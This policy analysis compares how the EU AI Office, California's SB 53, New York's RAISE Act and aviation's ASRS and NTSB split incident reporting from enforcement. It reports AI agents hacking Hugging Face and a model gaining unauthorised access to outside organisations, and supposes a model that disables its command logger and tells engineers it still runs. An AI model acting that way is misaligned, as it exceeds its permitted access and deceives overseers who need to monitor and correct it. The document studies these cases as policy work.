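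The Office's powers before a model's release are less clear. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act gives only weak support for this. The 2026 amendment kept the exclusion in Article 2(8) for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore refuse a pre-release evaluation by arguing that the Act did not yet apply. AISI has no legal powers, but it often sees models weeks before their launch.

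### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act keeps one part of monitoring separate from decisions. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts to a scientific panel that advises the Office and national authorities. Article 68 requires them to be independent of every AI developer, to declare their interests publicly, and to take instructions from nobody. They can send the Office a "qualified alert", which is a formal warning about a model, but they cannot decide how the Office responds.

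Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the criteria for systemic risk and its developer should therefore have stricter duties. This is a low threshold. If a panel member found that a model on sale in Europe would help users shut down electricity grids, the panel could send an alert without proving that anyone could carry out such an attack.

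The expert might want to see the developer's own tests before issuing an alert. The panel cannot demand information itself, but it can send the Commission a substantiated request. Under Article 91(3), the Commission "may" then demand the information from the developer.

The alert must name a point of contact at the developer, describe the facts, and give the panel's reasons. It must also include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as the results of experiments its members ran on their own initiative.

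The Office must then evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that the Office must process a complete alert within two weeks of receiving it. The Office can ask the expert for more information before it decides, and must inform the Board before it acts. It could then demand the developer's test results, evaluate the model's knowledge of power grids, and eventually require better safeguards or a recall.

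The Office may also close the alert without taking any of these steps. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts as a trigger for "follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals only explain a law and are not binding. Article 90 requires the Office to tell the Board about the measures it takes, but not to tell anyone why it closed an alert. The panel can therefore count on a quick decision, but not on the reasons that a full duty to respond would include. Article 68 also binds the experts to confidentiality, so an expert who disagreed with the Office might be unable to publish the evidence.

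The panel also has close ties to the Commission, despite its independence rules. The Commission selects the panel's members and can appoint them to evaluate models, so an expert who warned about a model could later test it for the Office. The EU separates the two jobs more fully in food safety, where an agency assesses risks and the Commission decides how to respond.

### Who supervises products built on the models

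National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI products. In several fields, these authorities are sector regulators. Article 74 normally assigns supervision of AI in medical devices to the authority that already supervises those devices, and supervision of a bank's high-risk AI to its financial supervisor.

The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, moved some of this work to the EU level. The original Act let the AI Office supervise a product whose maker had also developed the underlying model, but did not give it sole authority. Under the new Article 75, the Office is the only supervisor of such products, with some exceptions. Its exclusive role also covers products whose model was developed by another company in the same group, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing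 AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

| AI product | Usual supervisor since 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
| AI built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| A medical device that contains AI | National medical device authority |
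| A bank's credit-scoring system | National financial supervisor |
| A safety component in an electricity grid | National market surveillance authority |

According to the amendment's recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission already had sole responsibility for general-purpose models, and putting it in charge of the products most closely tied to them would make supervision more coherent. National authorities kept responsibility mainly where a sector had its own supervision. The division broadly follows the distinction between a model and its use, except that the Office supervises both when one company controls both.

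### What national authorities can ask of the Office

In the earlier example of a general-purpose model giving wrong drug doses inside a hospital product, a national authority would supervise the product and the AI Office would supervise the model. If the authority could not finish its investigation because it lacked information about the model, it could send the Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). The Office would have to supply whatever it considered relevant within 30 days, using its own powers to get the information from the developer if necessary. The authority could also ask the Commission, under Article 88(2), to use its other powers over the model, such as the power to evaluate it. It could call on members of the scientific panel for help too, possibly for a fee. The MHRA has no comparable right to AISI's help.

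In return for the products they lost to the Office, national authorities gained the right to request assessments of them. Under Article 75(2a), an authority with good reason to suspect that such a product breaks the Act can ask the Office to assess the matter. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request. It has four months, a long time in a field that changes this quickly, to say whether it intends to use its powers or explain why not.

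Both sides must also share some information without being asked. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, and the Office must share with them what it learns from monitoring the products it supervises. But Articles 88 to 94 do not require the Office to send national authorities its findings about models. This is a weakness, because a medical device authority that has never heard of a flaw in a model will not know to ask about it.

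These arrangements are largely untested. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk products to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 30-day procedure covers only investigations of high-risk products, so national authorities will have few occasions to use it before those duties apply.

### First use of the powers

The Office began by asking for documents. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission sent information requests on safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies.

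Ten days later, a journalist asked the Commission about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

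OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents about their incidents that summer. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced this in Dublin in October and said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The requests may have been part of the September batch or a separate step.

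The Act may not apply to these incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from a testing environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The companies could point to Article 2(8), which excludes testing before release. But the exclusion does not cover models already on the market or "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test takes place in real-world conditions once an agent breaks into another company's computers, and the companies could reply that they never planned such a test. The Commission would have a stronger case if the same models, or closely related ones, were already on sale in Europe. It could then ask whether the companies had managed the risks of those models properly.

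The first formal cases may soon settle some of this. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Office could open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might be delayed until January.

### The dispute over Mythos

The EU also had trouble accessing Anthropic's Mythos, which the company gave only to a limited number of approved organisations. In June, the American export controls cut off foreign users. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) presented this as a "wake-up call".

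On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA was already testing it. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that talks with the company had taken five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

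For most of those five months, the Commission could only request access, because Article 92 did not apply until August. Anthropic agreed less than six weeks after the article began to apply. The new power may have influenced its decision, or the talks may have been nearly complete anyway. ENISA also received access, although it has only a seat on an advisory forum under the Act and none of the AI Office's powers over models.

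Even after August, Anthropic might have had a legal reason to refuse. The Act covers only models supplied on the EU market. According to a heise report that Cornelißen cites, the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. If no European customer had Mythos, Anthropic could have argued that Article 92 did not apply to the model. The same problem arose with its next model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially limited to US organisations. A developer can apparently keep its most dangerous model away from the Office's evaluators by not offering it in Europe, although it then loses European sales.

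Article 92, like a British access law, would be weaker if the US government objected, because a US developer might accept a fine rather than defy its own government.

### What combining the jobs gains

The clearest advantage of combining monitoring and enforcement is that the Office has a legal right of access. When it found the two companies' voluntary documents inadequate, it could follow up with requests backed by fines. AISI had no comparable remedy when Anthropic held back a model. The companies' answers are not public, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the Office learned more this way.

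A single body also avoids a gap between finding a problem and acting on it, because the Office's evaluators and the staff who draft orders to developers work from the same evidence. Nobody has to repeat a test before trusting the result.

The record so far suggests a more modest gain in speed. The incidents happened in July, the Commission announced its requests to the two companies in October, and it will open formal cases in December at the earliest. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic within about a day. The European delay is partly because the powers did not exist until August, but the Commission also has to establish the facts and may have to defend its decision in court. Merging the monitoring body with the regulator does not shorten those steps.

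### What it may cost

The EU's rules give developers a reason for defensive disclosure, or telling a regulator less for fear of punishment. The Office must state the possible fines in every request for information under Article 91. The European Commission's implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to fine a developer for an infringement. That period restarts whenever the Commission requests documents or access to a model, or invites the developer to a "structured dialogue", so a conversation that looks like monitoring can also give the Commission more time to impose a fine.

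Under Article 75a, the Office may use information it collects about products only for the purposes of the Act. This would stop officials from using it to enforce unrelated laws, but punishing a breach of the Act is one of those purposes, so the restriction would not reassure a developer that has a breach to disclose. When setting fines over products, the Office has to consider whether the company reported its own breach. Article 101, which governs fines over models, does not mention self-reporting.

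There is little evidence that developers withhold information. The Office's complaint about the summer's documents fits the theory, but the companies may have answered different questions from the ones the Office cared about. A fair test would compare what one developer told the AI Office and AISI about the same incident, but outsiders cannot do this while most of the documents are confidential.

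Assessments may also come under political pressure. Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, and Article 68 protects the panel's experts from instructions. Article 64, which governs the AI Office, has no such guarantee. The Office works for commissioners who also want European companies to adopt AI and who negotiate over trade with the United States. They could want a lenient assessment to protect a trade deal, or a severe one to look firm. Regnier spoke of recalls before the Office had opened a formal case, which could make it awkward for the Office to conclude later that little was wrong.

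This is a risk in the design, not a documented abuse. The Act leaves the structure open to change, since Article 112 requires the Commission to report by August 2029 on whether enforcement might need a separate EU agency. In that report, the Commission will be judging an arrangement that gives it much of its power over AI.

Monitoring and enforcement also compete for the same skilled people. The amendment gave the Office more products to supervise and more requests to answer. An alert has a deadline of two weeks, a request for information about a model 30 days, and a request to assess a product four months. Studying where AI research is heading has no deadline, so the Office would probably postpone it first in a busy month. Lawmakers seem to have foreseen a shortage, because a recital in the amendment, on EUR-Lex, says the Office should have "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with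 technical expertise. However, the EU's budget procedure determines how many it gets. No published figures show whether enforcement has already displaced monitoring.

The Office can also bring in outside evaluators. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the independence of the evaluation but may exclude some of the most experienced testers, because developers are their usual customers.

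## California and New York: who receives the reports and who enforces

In California, two offices share the work that the European AI Office does alone. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, developers of frontier models report incidents and internal risks to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES otherwise coordinates the state's response to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the law. New York copied much of SB 53 but also let the office that receives the reports make rules.

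### What developers must send

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

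A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

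Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

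Only the last can apply before harm occurs. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police rather than Cal OES.

Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their risk assessments for internal deployment, either quarterly or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to ask for the full assessment, the model's activity logs or access to the model.

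### Where a report can go

Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, and it may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". This wording probably covers the Attorney General and the state's sector regulators, though it names neither. Cal OES could therefore warn a state banking or health regulator about a faulty model, but it has no duty to do so, and the regulator would have no duty to respond.

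The summaries about internal deployment are more closely guarded. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict them to personnel with "a specific need to know". The Attorney General's staff arguably need to see them, because the Attorney General can penalise a developer for failing to send a proper summary. But the Legislature expressly allowed Cal OES to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports and gave no such permission for the summaries, which suggests that it meant to keep them inside Cal OES. Cal OES could presumably still tell the Attorney General that a summary had never arrived, since this would reveal nothing about its contents.

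Incident reports, internal-deployment summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. It must combine and anonymise the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report does not cover the internal-deployment summaries, so even lawmakers may learn nothing from them.

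### What the split achieves

Developers may be a little more candid in their reports because the people who read them do not bring the enforcement cases. The penalties probably do more to encourage candor. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report an incident, fails to send or publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about its risks, or does not follow its own framework. Having an incident is not itself a violation, so a developer that reports one promptly removes one ground for a penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty section does not cover them.

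However, SB 53 does not restrict how incident reports can be used. If a report shows that a developer ignored its own framework, Cal OES can pass it to the Attorney General, who can use it in court. When deciding whether to share a report, officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security, but they are not required to consider whether sharing it would discourage future reports. A cautious lawyer would therefore write every report as though the Attorney General would read it. Aviation's confidential reporting schemes offer stronger protection.

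The split also means that the Attorney General enforces duties without receiving the documents that would show whether developers have met them. Whistleblowers can provide some evidence. SB 53 protects employees who give the Attorney General or a federal authority evidence of a violation or a serious danger to the public, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed which employees qualify. An older California law protects other employees who report violations.

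Neither office can order a developer to fix a model or stop using it. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, while the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent. A developer might accept the $1 million penalty to keep an incident quiet, although the damage to its reputation could cost far more.

### Who reads the reports, and what has arrived

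Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs developers and the public to a secure portal for their reports. The centre's staff presumably know how to assess a computer intrusion, but judging whether a model's deception makes a catastrophe more likely is a different skill. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to hire people with that skill, or require developers to pay for them. At least one specialist in AI policy joined Cal OES in 2026, but Cal OES has not published the size or qualifications of the team that reads the reports.

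The public does not yet know how many reports Cal OES has received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which lists the annual reports Cal OES must submit to the Legislature, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and shows none filed.

The best-known incident of 2026, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, may not have produced a mandatory report. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the hack to meet SB 53's threshold. The hack apparently killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The deception category might still have applied, but officials would have had to find that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts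 as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the office of State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had to be reported.

A monitoring office that does not hear of such an event misses much of the information it exists to collect. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that even OpenAI had asked the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards.

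### Choices that California has yet to make

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what they say. The study identifies three early choices: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to triage information about incidents.

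Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions that decide who is covered, but only the Legislature can change them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final law dropped this power, which would probably have been useful because a threshold based on training compute can go out of date faster than a legislature amends its laws.

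No office has clear authority to decide how detailed a framework must be. The Attorney General could sue a developer over a vague framework, and the ruling would guide other companies, but this would take a long time. Cal OES could publish advice, which might become de facto regulation if developers expected the Attorney General to rely on it.

Cal OES triages the reports, and the lack of specialists could matter most at this step. Recipients may stop reading the reports if it passes on every one, but a sector regulator may miss one that concerns its field if it holds most of them back.

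Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its network of outside evaluators, make sure developers report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The study's judgements come from people close to the subject. Since working on the study, one author has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

California has already started on some of this. In September, Newsom told agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after vetoing a tougher bill (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) gives the resulting recommendations, which include state baseline standards, wider incident reporting, a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and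 mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. Newsom had also signed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors.

The recommendations are not binding unless lawmakers adopt them. In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would require developers to disclose loss-of-control incidents, lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. If lawmakers gave the shutdown power to Cal OES, developers would send their incident reports to an office that could shut down their models. Giving the power to another agency would keep reporting separate from enforcement, but Cal OES would then need a firm duty to pass on warnings within hours.

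### New York puts the reports inside a regulator

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that the legislature first passed would have sent developers' redacted safety plans to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, and let the Attorney General demand the unredacted versions, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a version that uses much of SB 53 and keeps some of the original.

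Hochul signed the final amendments, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. They send the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and remove the Attorney General's right to demand unredacted plans.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
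| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Schedule for internal-deployment summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to |
| Can the office pass on those summaries? | SB 53 does not expressly allow it | Yes, to other government bodies |
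| Rule-making by the office | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards | Rules to implement the Act, which may add reporting duties |
| Maximum penalty the Attorney General can seek | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First annual report | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

The New York office is therefore both a monitoring body and a narrow regulator. It can require more information, such as a follow-up report after an incident, but the Act does not expressly allow it to set safety limits for models or stop their release. The Attorney General brings the cases over unreported incidents, misleading statements and failures to follow frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) credits the department with "broad rulemaking and enforcement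 authority", which is right about rulemaking but overstates its power to enforce.

The office's own penalties enforce a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying a share of the office's costs. If it fails to file or gives false information, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing. The fine is trivial for such a company, but the required contributions to the office's costs give New York a way to pay for specialists. SB 53 gives Cal OES no such source of funding.

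Either state's office can let developers meet its reporting requirements by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. In New York, developers would still have to send the office a copy of each report. California's SB 53 has no such condition, so Cal OES could approve a federal standard and then stop receiving incident reports.

### One evasion, two states

Suppose a large developer has offices in San Francisco and New York, and staff in both use an unreleased model to write code. On 1 February 2027, engineers discover that the model switched off a program that recorded its commands, then told them the program was still running, but nobody has been hurt.

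The developer first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The model deceived the developer and subverted its monitoring during ordinary work, not a test. It is harder to decide whether this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. One manager might say that the model was only trying to finish a task faster, while another might answer that a model able to hide its commands could also hide a cyberattack.

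If the developer decides on the day of discovery that the event qualifies, it must report to New York's office by 4 February and to Cal OES by 16 February. New York's office must then consider telling the state's Attorney General, while Cal OES can decide whether to tell California's. Either Attorney General could go to court if the developer had reported late, misled the public or broken its own framework. Neither the Attorneys General nor the offices that received the reports could make the developer stop using the model.

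If the developer decides that the event does not qualify, it sends no incident report. The event might appear in the next quarterly summary, because the framework has to cover the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. But the developer writes that summary and could describe the risk without mentioning the 1 February event. An engineer who disagreed could go to California's Attorney General, but SB 53's special protection might not apply if the engineer's job did not involve risk. The older law would protect the engineer only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

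The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so New York might receive no report about a model that its developer used only in California. SB 53 does not clearly allow Cal OES to warn its New York counterpart, because "appropriate state agencies" may mean only California agencies. It also does not mention foreign bodies such as AISI.

A hospital that used an earlier version of the same model would have no right to learn of the deception, and neither would other developers whose models might behave the same way. A sector regulator would know only if one of the two offices chose to tell it. Lawmakers could read about the event eleven months later, in the annual reports due in January 2028, which would not identify the company.

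## Aviation: why incident reports and investigations were taken from the regulator

Like that hospital, American airlines were once badly placed to learn about dangers that others had already discovered. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountaintop, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

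That crew flew for United and reported their near miss to a new safety programme inside the company. United sent a notice to its own pilots, but the warning went no further, according to the magazine Aviation Safety. According to an older NASA newsletter, somebody had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation. The FAA therefore had information that might have saved the TWA crew, but no accepted way of getting it quickly to every airline.

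Today NASA collects the main confidential incident reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads accident investigations. The FAA does neither job, and it is the only one of the three agencies that can make rules for airlines.

### Why pilots would not report to the FAA

After the crash, the NTSB recommended that the FAA set up an incident reporting system, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a 1997 paper. In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential programme that it would run itself, and promised not to punish people for what they reported. *NASA's ASRS*, an Aero Crew News article for pilots, explains that crews saw reporting to the FAA as "confessing a crime to the police", and that most did not report despite repeated assurances.

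*Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a NASA paper, describes the FAA more favourably. It says the FAA quickly recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, and asked NASA to act as an "honest broker". By August 1975, when the FAA's own programme was about three months old, officials had drafted an agreement for NASA to take over, so nobody knows how many reports the FAA would eventually have attracted. But the FAA itself judged that a promise of leniency was less convincing from the body that could take away a pilot's licence.

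NASA had no power over pilots or airlines. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, it also had its own reason to accept, because its researchers wanted data on human error. The new system opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA agreed to pay for it, so the regulator still controlled the funding after giving up control of the reports.

### What happens to a report

A pilot who misreads a chart and climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude can send NASA an account of what happened and why. A safety analyst removes anything that could identify the pilot but keeps the details of the incident. NASA puts some of these accounts into a public database and discusses others in a monthly newsletter. If a report points to a hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts the organisation responsible and asks it to evaluate the problem, but NASA cannot require a remedy.

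The FAA may not seek information that might reveal the identity of anyone involved, and NASA may not release it to the FAA. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations also bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. This use restriction is strong because FAA officials never receive the names of those involved and so cannot easily misuse them.

The pilot also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the altitude error from radar data, it can still investigate and record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot filed a report within 10 days and meets the other conditions in the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46F. The error must have been inadvertent and must not show that the pilot lacks the competence to fly, and the FAA must have found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. Accidents and criminal offences get no protection.

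The FAA therefore gives up fairly little. It cannot use the pilot's admission, but it can still use its own evidence and act against reckless or repeated violations.

### What the reports are worth

In its early days the system received about 3,000 reports a year. By 1997 it received about 32,000 a year, and it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

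NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into a 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. It also traces the beginnings of a collision-warning system to ASRS, but acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) repeats a common view that much of commercial aviation's long improvement in safety came from learning through shared incident databases. Aircraft, navigation and training improved over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed.

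The reports are also a biased sample. In February 2026, pilots filed 69 percent of them, while air traffic controllers and mechanics each filed about 3 percent. Pilots often know at once that they have made a mistake, and the immunity gives them a personal reason to report it. A mechanic who fits a part badly may never find out. Counting reports therefore cannot show whether pilots or mechanics cause more danger.

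Trends in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a separate programme in which employees of its member companies report safety problems. According to its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that flying might have become safer, or that members might simply have been reporting less.

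*NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, an article by the consultancy Aerossurance, identifies the time a report takes to become useful as a further weakness. It also points out that voluntary reporting was not the only option. Britain introduced a mandatory scheme in the same year as ASRS, and the European Union now requires reports under a 2014 regulation. A mandatory scheme can fill some of the gaps that volunteers leave, although an inspector still cannot demand a report of an error that only the person who made it noticed.

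### An investigator outside the transport department

Congress separated accident investigation from the regulator in two steps. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* traces the work to 1926, when Congress assigned it to the Commerce Department. In 1967 Congress created the NTSB as an independent agency inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. The Transportation Safety Act of 1974 then removed the Board from the department, on the grounds that investigators had to be "totally separate and independent". A White House memo prepared for President Ford, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15223 Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1975), notes that the act also expanded the Board's powers and provided for it to submit its budget requests and legislative proposals concurrently.

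Congress was worried that accident investigations might expose failings at the Department of Transportation, which runs and regulates much of the transport system. In January 2024, for example, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The NTSB found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. It blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, but also listed the FAA's ineffective enforcement and auditing as a contributing factor, a finding that an FAA investigator would have had to make about colleagues.

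The President nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, though recent Supreme Court decisions may let the President remove them early. The Board's investigators can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for them. The Board can recommend rules but cannot make them.

| Power | FAA | NASA, for incident reports | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
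| Make binding safety rules | Yes | No | No |
| Demand evidence | Yes | No | Yes, for its investigations |
| Fine people or suspend licences | Yes | No | No, but it decides appeals against FAA penalties |
| Ground an unsafe type of aircraft | Yes | No | No |

The appeals do not fit neatly into the design. The Board cannot impose penalties, but pilots and mechanics can ask its judges to overturn an FAA decision to suspend or revoke their certificates. It received 284 such cases in 2025.

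A second use restriction protects the Board's investigations by limiting the evidence allowed in court. Section 1154 of Title 49 of the US Code bars anyone from using the Board's accident reports as evidence in a civil action for damages. If a finding about the missing bolts could decide a lawsuit, Boeing's lawyers would have more reason to dispute every step of the investigation. Passengers can still sue, but they have to prove the cause with other evidence, including the factual reports by the Board's investigators. Because the section mentions only claims for damages, it does not by itself stop the FAA from acting on what an investigation reveals.

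### The duty to respond

The Board's recommendations are not binding, but the Secretary of Transportation must give a formal written response to each one within 90 days, under section 1135 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. The response must say whether the Secretary intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. It must also include a timetable for anything to be adopted and detailed reasons for anything refused. The Board must publish the recommendation and the response in a free online database.

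Section 1135 also requires the Secretary to send Congress an annual list of the recommendations on airline operations that the department has yet to carry out or has recently refused. If the department has missed a deadline in its own timetable, the Secretary must explain why.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) updated its internal procedures in July, replacing an order from 1994. Agencies such as the FAA must now respond to urgent recommendations within 30 days and meet the NTSB's representatives at least quarterly. They must also tell the department's policy office about serious disagreements, including those over regulatory costs. This helps to prevent recommendations from stalling with junior officials, but the department still decides whether to act on them. Section 1135 requires only the Secretary to reply, although aircraft makers, airlines and the Army can receive recommendations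 too.

According to the NTSB, recipients have carried out 82 percent of its more than 13,000 closed recommendations. This figure somewhat overstates the system's success because it excludes recommendations that are still open. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* explains that closing a recommendation usually takes several years. At the end of 2025, the NTSB considered the FAA's response to 60 open recommendations unacceptable. That year, the NTSB closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptable and six as unacceptable.

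Other agencies with the same duty to respond to safety recommendations have done worse. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. The duty to respond makes such a record easy to compile, since every recommendation and response is public, but it has not been enough to change the record.

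### A recommendation that waited

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB had long urged the FAA to require ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots nearby aircraft and might have prevented the collision. Many aircraft already have to broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, but the FAA does not require the receiver.

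The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* records that the Board had called for the receivers after two aircraft collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019. After the Washington collision, the NTSB ran a simulation and found that a receiver would have alerted the jet's crew 59 and 35 seconds before impact. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the Board, told senators that the accident would not have happened if the jet had carried one. The simulation cannot prove how the pilots would have reacted, but they would have had plenty of time to change course after the first alert.

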